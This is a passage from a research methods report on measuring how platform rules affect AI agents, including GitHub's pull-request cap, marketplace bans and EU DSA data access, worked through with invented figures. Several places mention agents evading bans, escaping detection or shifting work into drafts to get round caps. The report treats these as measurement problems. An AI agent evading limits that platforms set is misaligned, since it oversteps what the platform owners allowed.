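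A limit on collection can also hide a rule's effect. Suppose a rule cuts posts from 60,000 a day to 30,000 (invented numbers). A collector limited to 36,000 posts a day would record a fall from 36,000 to 30,000, or 17 per cent instead of 50. To detect this, a researcher can divide the posts saved each day by the increase in Moltbook's own total, which the collector also saves. The archive files those totals under only 14 dates, against 78 for posts, so the researcher should first check that they cover the right weeks.

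Comments have larger gaps. The collector began saving them on 2 February, and only 23.8 per cent of the posts listed as having comments have even one in the archive. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) used an early release and found a period with 38,166 posts and no comments. A fault in collection would explain this, but without a record of when the site was working, the paper could not rule out that agents had really stopped commenting. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected far more comments, 6.7 million in 40 days, but Moltbook's API did not let them page through deep threads, and they had to collect 7,243 heavily discussed posts a second time.

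The archive keeps only the latest version of each record, so if an agent gains followers after a rule change, the new count replaces the old one. Researchers should therefore measure exposure from dated posts rather than profiles. Profiles have a field for the owner's X handle, which could help link agents to operators. Gautam and colleagues withhold the list of which agents follow which, because it might reveal which agents share an operator.

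Other Moltbook datasets are more limited. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the author from each of the 44,376 posts in *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* to protect privacy, so nobody can use the published data to follow an agent across a rule change. The dataset in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) has 3,050 posts instead of the planned 10,000, partly because of the API's rate limits. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and could change access again.

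### GitHub's event archives

GitHub publishes a feed of public events, such as the opening of a pull request. According to GitHub's documentation, each event includes its type and the ID and login of the account that triggered it. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) announced that from 30 January 2025 the feed would go back only 30 days, down from 90. For older events, researchers can use GH Archive, an independent project that saves the feed in hourly files.

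The files became less complete on 7 October 2025. As GitHub (2025) had announced that August, it removed summaries and counts of commits from the feed, along with some details of pull requests and the field that describes an author's association with a project. Researchers using the feed to find commit trailers that name an AI tool would therefore see agents' commits disappear that day. Those studying rules for outsiders could no longer use the association field to distinguish outsiders from members.

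Researchers can still get the missing details from GitHub's main API, one of the routes GitHub recommends. This takes many more requests, and it fails if someone has since deleted the project. The API may also return an author's current association with the project, so a contributor who joined after the rule could appear to have been a member before it. Fetching these details within hours of each event is safer.

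A collector can easily miss such a change. From October 2025 to 5 January 2026, a product from Harness, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, failed to record commits made outside pull requests, and the company had to fill the gap later. For the June 2026 cap on open pull requests, a 26-week baseline starts in December 2025, after GitHub's change, but a comparison with the same weeks a year earlier would mix data from before and after the change.

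### Payments, model providers and operators

Some agents pay for services with cryptocurrency. Public blockchains record these payments in a shared ledger that anyone can read. Old entries stay available, so a researcher can build a baseline for the period before a rule change even after the change has happened. But a transfer does not show whether a person or an agent made it, and one operator can use many addresses. Blockchain data works best for measuring total payments to a service that publishes its address. Even then, if the service starts to combine many purchases into one transfer, the number of transfers will fall even though agents buy as much as before.

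A model provider can follow an agent from one platform to another, which makes its logs unusually good for measuring displacement. Tool results pass through the model, so the logs may also contain platforms' messages refusing an action. But the provider's customers may not have agreed to research on their data. A researcher could ask the provider to run the analysis itself and release only weekly counts for each platform.

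Operators could donate their own logs, as people have already donated social media data to projects such as Mozilla's YouTube Regrets. Social media donors depend on what the platform chooses to export, as Stravato Emes (2026) points out in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*. TikTok, for example, has given users lists of links without the videos. Operators would avoid this problem because their own software writes the logs.

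The main weakness of donated logs is selection bias. Suppose 100 operators donate logs, and the 20 who evade a new ban stop donating. The remaining logs will show perfect compliance. Researchers should recruit operators before the platform announces a rule change, promise them confidentiality, and report how many leave and when.

### Access under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, gives researchers two rights to data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the difference. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, apply to the platform for it. Article 40(4) covers internal data, and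 a national regulator has to vet the researcher first.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for vetting. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that they need the data and the period requested, and that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

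The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides within 80 working days, unless it gives reasons for needing longer.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the conditions of access, and the dates on which access starts and ends.
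4. The platform provides the data or asks for an amendment, for example because it does not have the data. If it disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation.

Mediation can add 65 working days: 5 for the platform to propose it, 20 to start it and 40 to complete it. With the initial 80, the total is 145 working days, or 29 weeks, not counting the time spent on the amendment. A researcher should therefore ask the platform in writing to keep the relevant logs as soon as it announces a rule.

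#### Marketplaces and systemic risk

The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, includes these marketplaces and shopping services:

| Service | Monthly EU users (millions) | Country of the regulator that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Store | 181.3 | Luxembourg |
| Shein | 108 | Ireland |
| AliExpress | 104.3 | Netherlands |
| Temu | 75 | Ireland |
| Zalando | 74.5 (retail) | Germany |
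| Google Shopping | 70.8 | Ireland |
| Booking.com | Above 45 | Netherlands |

X is also on the list, and Reddit joined it on 31 August 2026, but eBay, GitHub and Moltbook are not on it. Amazon's designation may not help with the events described earlier, because the seller agreement covered the United States and Canada and the dispute with Perplexity was in US courts. A researcher would need to find a similar rule on one of Amazon's European sites.

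Agent activity is not itself a systemic risk under the DSA, so a proposal to study how agent networks adapt to restrictions would probably fail. The listed risks include illegal content, harm to elections and harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection. A proposal to study whether a marketplace's limits on shopping agents protect consumers would have a better chance, because the DSA also covers research on whether a platform's measures against these risks work. The applicant would still have to show that the limits are a measure against one of these risks.

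The data themselves are less of a problem. The delegated regulation lists prices, quantities, changelogs and test results for new features as examples of what researchers can request. It also requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, which partly addresses the objection in *Seeing in the dark* that outsiders cannot specify data they do not know exist. Researchers can also request data that the catalogues leave out.

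#### Applications in 2026

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, most of them for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. A day later, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access.

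*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the refusal on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not sufficiently justified the data and periods requested, or shown that it could keep the data secure. It had also not proved that its members worked at universities, because its documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts.

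Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants may do better.

The right to public data has produced clearer results. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, note that the access X offered researchers matched a commercial tier costing at least $5,000 a month. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the organisation Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain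 that the ruling lets researchers sue where they are based. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to go to court, so researchers seeking an urgent order in Germany should go to court within a month or two of being refused access.

### The minimum request to a marketplace

A marketplace is more likely to release counts than individual records. The smallest useful request is for daily counts of orders attempted, blocked and completed for each combination of exposure group and agent status, starting at least 26 weeks before the announcement. The researcher should define the exposure groups from behaviour before the announcement, and the marketplace should use the same method to detect agents throughout.

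In the invented example below, exposed accounts had used a shopping agent before the marketplace announced a ban, and unexposed accounts had not.

| Average orders per day (invented) | Completed before | Attempted after | Blocked after | Completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed accounts, agent detected | 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 250 |
| Exposed accounts, no agent detected | 2,000 | 2,150 | 0 | 2,150 |
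| Unexposed accounts, no agent detected | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |

Before the ban, the marketplace blocked nothing, so attempted orders equalled completed orders. After it, agents' completed orders fell by 75 per cent but their attempts fell by only 30 per cent, so many agents had not adapted. Among the exposed accounts, completed orders with no detected agent rose by 150 a day, either because people took over some of the shopping or because some agents escaped detection. These accounts' total orders still fell by 600 a day, or 20 per cent, while the unexposed accounts' orders did not change. Assuming parallel trends and no spillover, that fall is the estimated effect of the ban on the exposed accounts' orders.

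The researcher cannot tell from these counts whether the missing orders went to another marketplace, whether agents influenced one another, whether a model update changed their behaviour, or whether the fall came from thousands of operators or one very large one. To settle the last question, the researcher should ask for the number of operators in each group and the standard deviation of the change in their daily orders. If there were 2,500 exposed operators who responded independently, with a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the group's total change would be 3 × √2,500 = 150. A fall of 600 would be four standard errors from zero.

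Marketplaces often hide counts below a threshold, such as ten, to protect privacy. If a rule change pushes some groups' counts below the threshold, the rows with the largest falls disappear from the data. The researcher should ask the marketplace to merge small groups or combine days instead of leaving blanks.

### Obstacles and remedies

Many platforms' terms forbid automated collection, as eBay's do. The simplest remedies are to ask for permission or use an official API or an existing archive. On designated platforms, researchers who meet the DSA's conditions may have a stronger position. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that under the Commission's decision against X, a platform cannot use its terms to ban all scraping (automated copying of public pages) by such researchers, who do not need its prior approval. The decision also treats taking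 more than two months to answer a request as unlawful. Neither point helps with a study of eBay's ban, because eBay is not a designated platform.

A rule change can cut off the researcher as well as the agents. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. If a researcher collects data through the same API the agents use, a new price or rate limit can reduce the data collected on the same day it reduces the agents' activity. The researcher should log the collector's failed requests and have a second source that does not depend on that API, such as donated logs.

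Deleted posts cause a less obvious gap. Stravato Emes reports audits in which 17.7 to 23.3 per cent of posts became inaccessible within weeks. Suppose activity is constant, but a researcher collects all the posts just after a rule change, when a fifth of the older ones have disappeared. The baseline will be 20 per cent too low, and a rule with no effect will seem to raise activity by 25 per cent. Collecting every post at the same age, such as one day after it appears, prevents this.

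Operators may worry that logs will reveal customers' data or the instructions that give their agents an advantage. Pseudonyms and hashes help, but an unusual pattern of activity can still identify an operator, so researchers should publish only aggregate results. Platforms also cite trade secrets, but the delegated regulation on the DSA's route for vetted researchers treats commercial considerations as a reason to change how researchers get access, not as automatic grounds for refusal.

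A platform has an interest in whether its own rule appears to work, so an agreement should let the researcher publish any result and limit the platform's review to checking for confidential information, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The researcher should choose the outcomes before the platform shares any results, and ask for the code that produced the counts. The researcher can also check some of the data independently. For example, a few operators could donate logs of their blocked orders, and the researcher could see whether those orders appear in the marketplace's data.

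### Secure analysis, pre-registration and replication

A secure environment lets researchers analyse sensitive records on a controlled computer without taking copies away. When a regulator requires one under the DSA, its operator must show that it gives each researcher an individual login, restricts them to the approved data, logs their access and provides enough computing power. The platform may run the environment itself, but it cannot restrict researchers' analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows it. Researchers can save time by writing their code beforehand on made-up data with the same columns.

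Data provided through a secure environment may still be incomplete. Under the delegated regulation, platforms are expected to supply codebooks and changelogs, and the researcher should check these for changes in how the platform recorded data around the date of the rule change.

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the outcomes. For a rule-change study, the plan should specify the estimand, exposure groups, baseline, excluded dates and method. Fixing these in advance matters because a researcher who tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant result even if the rule had no effect. Rule changes are often public before a study begins, so the plan should also state which data the researcher has already seen. Regulators publish a summary of each approved DSA request, which covers the topic,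 the data and the conditions of access but not the analysis.

Independent replication is easiest with public data. Gautam and colleagues published their collection and analysis code with a fixed release of the archive, so another team can repeat their calculations exactly. Replication is harder with internal data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing such data outside the team, but a second team could apply for the same data or run the first team's code in the same secure environment. The researcher should arrange this in the original application, since access under the DSA ends on a fixed date and the platform may later delete the records.

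## Estimating the effect, worked through on GitHub's cap on open pull requests

No published study appears to have estimated how GitHub's cap on open pull requests affects coding agents. The design below is possible but untried, and its data are invented.

GitHub's cap of 17 June 2026 applies to users without write access. It counts their agents' pull requests but not drafts. According to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*, maintainers of a public repository can exempt up to 100 trusted users through a bypass list.

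The cap limits how many pull requests a user can have open at once, so how many they can submit depends on how quickly the project merges or closes them. If that takes an average of *W* weeks, a user with a cap of *c* can submit at most about *c* ÷ *W* a week. With a cap of three, that is 1.5 a week in a project that takes two weeks and 21 a week in a project that takes one day. If a shorter queue lets maintainers review faster, *W* falls and users can submit more. An agent can also make room by closing one of its own older pull requests, in which case submissions might hardly fall.

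On 6 August, GitHub added organisation-wide caps, which it presented as a way to manage limits centrally instead of one repository at a time. Each cap applies to a user's total across all the organisation's public repositories, according to GitHub's *조직 상호 작용에 대한 REST API 엔드포인트*, the Korean edition of its technical guide for organisations. In an organisation with 20 public repositories, separate caps of five would let a user have 100 pull requests open, while an organisation-wide cap of five allows only five. A study should therefore not pool repository caps and organisation-wide caps as one treatment.

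### Finding out which projects have a cap

Outsiders cannot look up a project's setting. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository interactions* says only administrators can view a repository's cap and only maintainers can view its bypass list. A researcher has to ask the maintainers or find a public statement.

Even an administrator who queries the setting sees only the current cap, not the date it began. Ideally, maintainers would use a script to record the setting every day, starting before they adopt a cap. They should run the script themselves, because the permission it needs also allows changes to the cap.

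The GRASS mailing list shows how easily an outsider could get the date wrong. On 20 August, Karlovská suggested a cap, and her colleague Edouard Choinière replied that he had already set a cap of 20 when GitHub released the feature. A study that used the date of her message would place the cap about two months late. It might also find no effect, because Choinière chose a high number to avoid bothering regular contributors and mainly wanted to prevent a flood from a single user.

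Some projects may have had the cap before 17 June. A day after the launch, GitHub published a comment from a maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, who said the limits had already made his team want to review pull requests again.

Hidden caps among the comparison projects make the estimated effect too small. If a tenth of those projects have an equally effective cap, the estimate will be nine-tenths of the true effect.

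### Choosing dates and projects

Operators could have heard about the cap before June. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* promised limits on how many pull requests new or unknown users could make, and *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 6 May that the limits were due that month. Few operators could have known which projects would adopt a cap, but ending the baseline in April keeps any early reaction out of it.

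The baseline should also start after 13 February, when GitHub began letting projects close pull requests to outsiders. That leaves ten whole weeks, from 16 February to 26 April. A follow-up of six whole weeks, from 22 June to 2 August, ends before organisation-wide caps began. The researcher can report the eight weeks in between separately. GitHub began letting projects restrict new issues on 29 June, during the follow-up, so a count of issues would be a poor measure of displaced work.

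Most projects receive too few agentic pull requests for this study. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou in which the median repository received one or two in three months of 2025. Numbers may have risen since, but a project that gets 40 a week is still unusual. The researcher should select busy projects by their activity before 16 February, because choosing them for being busy during the baseline period would build in regression to the mean.

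GitHub was also planning to let maintainers archive pull requests, which Mitchell describes as hiding closed ones from public view. If capped projects archive more than others, a later count will miss some of the pull requests they received, so the researcher should save each pull request soon after it opens.

### The basic estimate

Suppose 30 projects adopted a cap of three open pull requests between 17 and 21 June, and 60 similar projects did not. The table counts agentic pull requests from users without write access. It covers operators the researcher identified before the cap, to avoid errors from label changes.

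| Per project per week (invented) | Baseline | Follow-up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped projects, ordinary pull requests | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Other projects, ordinary pull requests | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Capped projects, drafts | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Other projects, drafts | 8 | 9 | +1 |

The formula for difference-in-differences is:

effect = (capped after − capped before) − (others after − others before)

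For ordinary pull requests, this gives (24 − 40) − (33 − 30) = −19. For drafts, it gives (18 − 10) − (9 − 8) = +7. The cap therefore moved 7 of the 19 missing pull requests into drafts, leaving a net fall of 12.

Authors can mark a draft as ready for review after opening it. The researcher should count each pull request once, by its status when it opened, and record when each draft is marked ready. If operators mark a draft as ready as soon as the cap leaves room for it, the cap has delayed their work rather than prevented it.

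The estimate assumes parallel trends. With Y(0) for the outcome without a cap and E for an average, the assumption is:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before, capped projects] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before, other projects]

In this example, the assumption means that the capped projects would have risen from 40 to 43 without the cap. Assuming equal percentage growth instead would make the estimated effect −20.

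There are reasons to doubt the assumption. A maintainer of Homebrew, a package manager, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had long been submitting many pull requests that needed near-identical review, and that AI had accelerated this. Help Net Security also reports that code pushes and pull requests from developers in one economy to public repositories in another rose by 16 per cent from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. If projects that adopt caps attract more of this growth than other projects do, their submissions would have risen by more than 3 without the cap, and the cap reduced them by more than 19.

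#### Merge rates

GitHub expects a cap to make contributors more selective, which could raise the share of pull requests that a project merges. But that share can also change because the cap changes which tasks agents attempt. Suppose a project merges 80 per cent of small fixes and 25 per cent of new features, both before and after the cap. If small fixes make up a larger proportion of pull requests after the cap, the overall share merged will rise even though neither rate has changed.

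| Pull requests per week (invented) | Fixes | Features | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 20 | 20 | 21 | 52.5% |
| After the cap | 20 | 4 | 17 | 70.8% |

The merge rate rises by 18 percentage points although neither type of submission has improved, and the project merges four fewer changes a week. Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem in comparisons of language models. In her invented example, one model does at least as well as another on both easy and difficult requests but succeeds on only 81 per cent of requests overall, against 87 per cent for the other, because its better answers encourage users to make harder requests. A study of the cap should report merge rates separately for each type of task, along with the number of merged changes.

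### Regression and event-study estimates

Researchers usually calculate difference-in-differences with a regression:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + β × Capped(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the number of submissions to project *i* in week *t*. α(i) accounts for stable differences between projects, λ(t) accounts for anything that affects all projects equally in a week, and ε(i,t) is the remaining variation. Capped(i,t) is 1 if the project has a cap that week and 0 otherwise. With the invented data, β is −19.

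An event study replaces β with a separate estimate for each week:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + Σ β(k) × Capped group(i) × Week k(t) + ε(i,t)

Capped group(i) is 1 for the 30 capped projects in every week, and Week k(t) is 1 only in week *k*. The sum omits one reference week, usually the last week of the baseline, so each β(k) is the gap between the two groups in week *k* minus the gap in the reference week.

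| Week (invented) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fourth-last of the baseline | +1 |
| Third-last | −1 |
| Second-last | 0 |
| Last (reference) | 0 |
| First of the follow-up | −12 |
| Second | −18 |
| Third | −22 |
| Fourth | −21 |
| Fifth | −21 |
| Sixth | −20 |

The six follow-up estimates average −19. The effect takes about three weeks to develop, as one would expect if operators use up their free places before the cap constrains them. It then weakens slightly, which might be the start of a recovery or just noise.

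The baseline estimates stay close to zero, so the groups moved together before the cap, but a small divergence would be hard to see. The middle of the baseline is 16 weeks before the middle of the follow-up, so if the gap between the groups was changing by 0.5 a week regardless of the cap, that drift would account for 8 of the 19. Over the ten-week baseline, it would move the gap by only 4.5, which would be easy to miss in weekly estimates with a margin of error of ±6. The researcher should report how large a drift the baseline can rule out.

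### Projects that adopt the cap at different times

Suppose 20 of the 60 comparison projects adopt a cap in August. The next table continues the invented data on ordinary pull requests.

| Per project per week (invented) | Baseline | June–July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 projects that adopt in June | 40 | 24 | 28 |
| 20 projects that adopt in August | 36 | 39 | 27 |
| 40 projects that never adopt | 27 | 30 | 32 |

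A regression with a single β uses some poor comparisons here. For example, it compares the August adopters with the June adopters, whose submissions rose by 4 between June–July and September, partly because their cap was becoming less effective. That comparison gives (27 − 39) − (28 − 24) = −16. Comparing the August adopters with the projects that never adopted gives (27 − 39) − (32 − 30) = −14, which is correct if trends are parallel.

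Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed an estimator that avoids using already treated units as comparisons. It calculates a separate effect for each group *g* (the units that adopt at the same time) in each period *t*. Corpus and colleagues, who used it in their Change.org study, define this effect as:

ATT(g,t) = E[Y(g) in period t − Y(0) in period t, for group g]

ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated. Y(g) is a project's outcome if it adopts the cap when group *g* did, and Y(0) is its outcome if it never adopts the cap. The estimate is the group's change in outcome since its last period without a cap, minus the change among projects that still had no cap in period *t*.

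For the June adopters, this gives −19 in June–July and (28 − 40) − (32 − 27) = −17 in September. For the August adopters, it gives −14 in September. Weighting the September effects by the number of projects gives (30 × −17 + 20 × −14) ÷ 50, or about −16. The researcher can also average by time since adoption to tell whether the cap is losing its effect or worked less well for later adopters.

### Bunching at the cap

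Bunching, a build-up of users at or just below a limit, provides evidence about the cap that doesn't depend on weekly totals. This table shows how many ordinary pull requests each outside user has open on a given day.

| Open pull requests per user | Users expected without a cap (invented) | Users with a cap of three (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 200 | 205 |
| 3 | 90 | 170 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 |
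| 5 or more | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 |

The number of users above the cap falls from 110 to 15. Those 15 are on the bypass list or opened their pull requests before the cap began. Of the other 95, 80 now have exactly three open pull requests and 5 have two, perhaps because their operators are leaving room to open another. The remaining 10 have no ordinary pull requests open.

This comparison estimates how many users the cap constrains. Here it is about a tenth of them, so averaging over all users would dilute the effect. The comparison does not show where the missing pull requests went. The researcher also has to estimate the column without a cap, for example from the same projects' baseline or from uncapped projects of similar size. With a cap of 20, like the one in GRASS, there may be no users bunched at the cap.

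Bunching can also reveal an undisclosed cap. If many outsiders have exactly three pull requests open and almost none have four, the project probably has a cap of three. A researcher could use this to remove the project from the comparison group, but not to date its cap, because the date would then come from the outcome being measured.

### Margins of error and few clusters

The 30 capped projects provide 180 weekly observations after the cap, but these are not independent, because a project that is busy one week tends to be busy the next. Standard errors clustered by project allow for any correlation within a project. A simple alternative is to reduce each project to one number, its change from baseline to follow-up, and compare these changes between the two groups of projects.

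Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 15 among the 30 capped projects and 12 among the 60 others. The standard error of the difference is √(15² ÷ 30 + 12² ÷ 60), or about 3.1, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −25 to −13. If several projects belong to one organisation, the standard error should be clustered by organisation. Agents that share an operator or a model can still make separate projects react alike, which raises the design effect and widens the true interval.

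Clustered standard errors become unreliable when only a few projects have a cap. Randomisation inference is an alternative:

1. Calculate the estimate with the real capped projects.
2. Pretend that a different set of the same size had the cap, and calculate it again.
3. Repeat this for every possible set.
4. Find the share of sets, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one.

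That share is the p-value. With 5 capped projects out of 20, there are 15,504 possible sets, so the test can be precise. With 2 out of 6, there are only 15, and the p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 15, or 0.067, however large the effect. The test checks whether chance could produce the estimate, but it doesn't correct for selection, because it treats every set as equally likely to adopt a cap, which isn't true when projects choose their own.

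### When there are few or no comparison projects

If a rule reaches everyone at once, as Canada's message fee almost did, the researcher can use an interrupted time series. This method projects the baseline forward and compares it with what happened:

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × After(t) + d × Weeks since the rule(t) + ε(t)

The baseline starts at *a* and grows by *b* per week. After(t) is 0 before the rule and 1 after it, and Weeks since the rule(t) is 0 until the rule begins. The coefficient *c* is the immediate effect, and *d* is the change in the weekly growth rate. The method needs a long, stable baseline, and the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that happens on the same date. It should be a last resort for GitHub's cap, because uncapped projects are available for comparison.

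Synthetic control suits a rule that reaches one or a few large units, such as a single famous project that no other project resembles closely. The researcher gives each uncapped project *j* a weight *w*(j), usually with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average follows the capped project through the baseline. The estimated effect in week *t* is:

Y(capped,t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j,t)

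Suppose a capped project received 50 submissions a week in the baseline, and two uncapped projects received 70 and 30. Giving each uncapped project a weight of one half reproduces the 50. If the uncapped projects then rise to 76 and 34, their weighted average is 55. If the capped project falls to 35, the estimated effect is 35 − 55 = −20 submissions a week. In practice, the weights should match the baseline week by week, not just on average. To judge whether −20 is unusual, the researcher can repeat the calculation for each uncapped project as if it had adopted the cap.

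OpenClaw would be an awkward candidate because its baseline includes a restriction that other projects lacked. One of its maintainers told GitHub that the project had already built its own bots to fight spam.

### Two real studies with and without a comparison group

Corpus and colleagues could compare against countries that did not yet have the AI tool they were studying. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* used a Bayesian structural time-series model instead, because AI coding tools reached all projects and left none unaffected for comparison.

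| | Change.org | AI contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Access to an AI writing tool | The surge in AI-assisted contributions |
| Start | Full launch in October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Counterfactual | Petitions from Australia | Forecast from 2023 and 2024 |
| Data | 277,496 petitions | 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues |
| Main increase | 55 words in the median petition (95% interval 49 to 62) | 6.8% more pull requests a week |
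| Main decline | 4.65 points in the share reaching ten signatures (1.55 to 7.74) | 18.2% in the merge rate of one-time contributors |

The Change.org study used the regression with a single β, replacing projects with countries, and also made weekly estimates. It compared against Australia, which lacked the tool and whose petitions had followed similar trends before the tool was introduced elsewhere. New Zealand and India also lacked the tool, but their trends differed, so Corpus and colleagues used them only in a synthetic control, which gave consistent results.

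The study's weak point is that it compares three treated countries mainly with one other, Australia, so anything that affected only Australian petitions in those ten weeks could look like an effect of the tool. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, for example. The study clustered its standard errors by month, which does not allow for a shock to one country that lasts the whole ten weeks. Randomisation inference would help little, since there are only four ways to choose three countries out of four and the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. The change of 55 words is too large and sudden for this weakness to matter much. The fall in signatures is less certain because its confidence interval comes within 1.6 points of zero.

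A Bayesian structural time-series model is a more flexible interrupted time series. In its simplest form, it treats the outcome as a level that drifts from week to week, plus noise:

Y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t) and μ(t + 1) = μ(t) + η(t)

The model estimates from the baseline how much the level μ drifts (η) and how noisy the weekly data are (ε). It then simulates many possible continuations, and the researcher checks where the real data fall among them. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* reports a 99.9 per cent probability that the number of pull requests was above the forecast.

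That probability applies only to the forecast and doesn't show what caused the increase. The simple model predicts no growth, so any ordinary growth in 2025 would count as an effect of AI. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out other changes that year, such as platform growth. A single project could also strongly affect the total. Weekly pull requests in Elastic's Kibana repository rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the 520 extra pull requests a week across all 294 repositories. The paper also removed accounts with bot markers in their names, so its count leaves out agents that submit from their own bot accounts.

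In its figures, about 497 of the extra weekly pull requests came from people who contributed to a project more than once, and only about 25 from people who contributed once. A cap never blocks someone who submits a single pull request, because they have no others open. So in these projects a cap could at least apply to the main source of growth, although some of the repeat contributors probably had write access.

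The same kind of model is more convincing with a comparison series. Corpus and colleagues tested whether the tool changed how many people wrote petitions. Because participation had followed different trends in the treated and untreated countries, they analyzed this outcome with a Bayesian model that drew on data from the untreated countries, instead of difference-in-differences, and found no significant effect. A study of the cap could similarly use submissions to uncapped projects to help predict submissions to capped ones.

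### Interference between projects

The estimate of −19 assumes that the cap did not affect the other projects. The researcher can test this with exposure mapping, which assigns each project a measure of how strongly the rule could affect it through other projects. Here, a project's exposure could be the share of its baseline submissions that came from operators who also submitted to capped projects.

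| Ordinary pull requests per project per week (invented) | Number of projects | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped, no shared contributors | 30 | +1 |
| Uncapped, shared contributors | 30 | +5 |
| All uncapped | 60 | +3 |

Comparison projects that shared no contributors with capped projects gained only 1 pull request on average, while those that did share contributors gained 5. If the linked projects would otherwise also have gained 1, the other 4 moved there from capped projects, which raised the average across all 60 comparison projects by 2. Using only the unlinked projects as the comparison changes the estimate from −19 to −16 − 1 = −17.

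The researcher can then estimate the network outcome. The capped projects lost 30 × 17 = 510 ordinary pull requests a week. Of these, 30 × 7 = 210 became drafts and 30 × 4 = 120 moved to linked projects, so almost two-thirds were still on GitHub. The total number of pull requests therefore fell by 180 a week, or 6 per capped project.

When exposure varies continuously, a regression can include it:

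Change(i) = a + τ × Capped(i) + δ × Exposure(i) + ε(i)

The direct effect is τ, and δ is the effect on an uncapped project whose submissions all came from affected operators. For τ to include the whole response of capped projects, their exposure should be zero.

The map may miss some links, because an operator whose agent meets a cap can send it to a project where it has never worked. Accounts on GitHub are public, so the researcher can check for this by counting submissions to the unlinked projects from operators who were active in capped ones. Projects with no shared contributors may also be smaller or more specialised than the capped projects, which makes parallel trends less likely. The researcher should therefore repeat the event study with only these projects as the comparison group.

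For organisation-wide caps, the researcher should treat the organisation as the unit, because the cap itself makes the repositories affect one another. A user who reaches the total in one repository cannot submit to any of the others.

### Placebo tests

A researcher can test the method on earlier dates without a rule change, called placebo dates. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* tried January 2024 and found no significant effect on pull requests but did find one on issues, so the paper treats its results for issues with more caution. The test is only mildly reassuring for pull requests because it had one year of earlier data instead of two and could have missed a moderate false effect.

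For the cap, the ten-week baseline, eight-week gap and six-week follow-up add up to 24 weeks. A researcher with 26 weeks of earlier records could try only three starting weeks, and the resulting periods would overlap almost completely. Two years of records would allow more starting weeks. If 19 of them gave estimates between −6 and +5, the real estimate of −19 would be the most extreme of 20, although overlap between the periods would weaken this evidence.

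A placebo outcome is one that the rule should not affect. A good choice is the number of submissions from users who have nothing else open in the project, because even the strictest cap lets them open one. If these submissions fell by 30 per cent in capped projects but did not change elsewhere, something other than the cap, such as a hostile announcement from the maintainers, would probably have caused part of the main effect. Submissions from users with write access are a weaker test, since maintainers who spend less time on reviews may write more code themselves.

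### A pre-registered plan

Corpus and colleagues pre-registered their difference-in-differences analysis and noted which analyses went beyond the plan, such as measuring how similar petitions became. A plan for the invented study could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average effect of a repository cap on weekly ordinary agentic pull requests, in projects that adopted one from 17 to 21 June 2026 |
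| Sample | Public repositories with at least 20 agentic pull requests a week from outsiders before 16 February |
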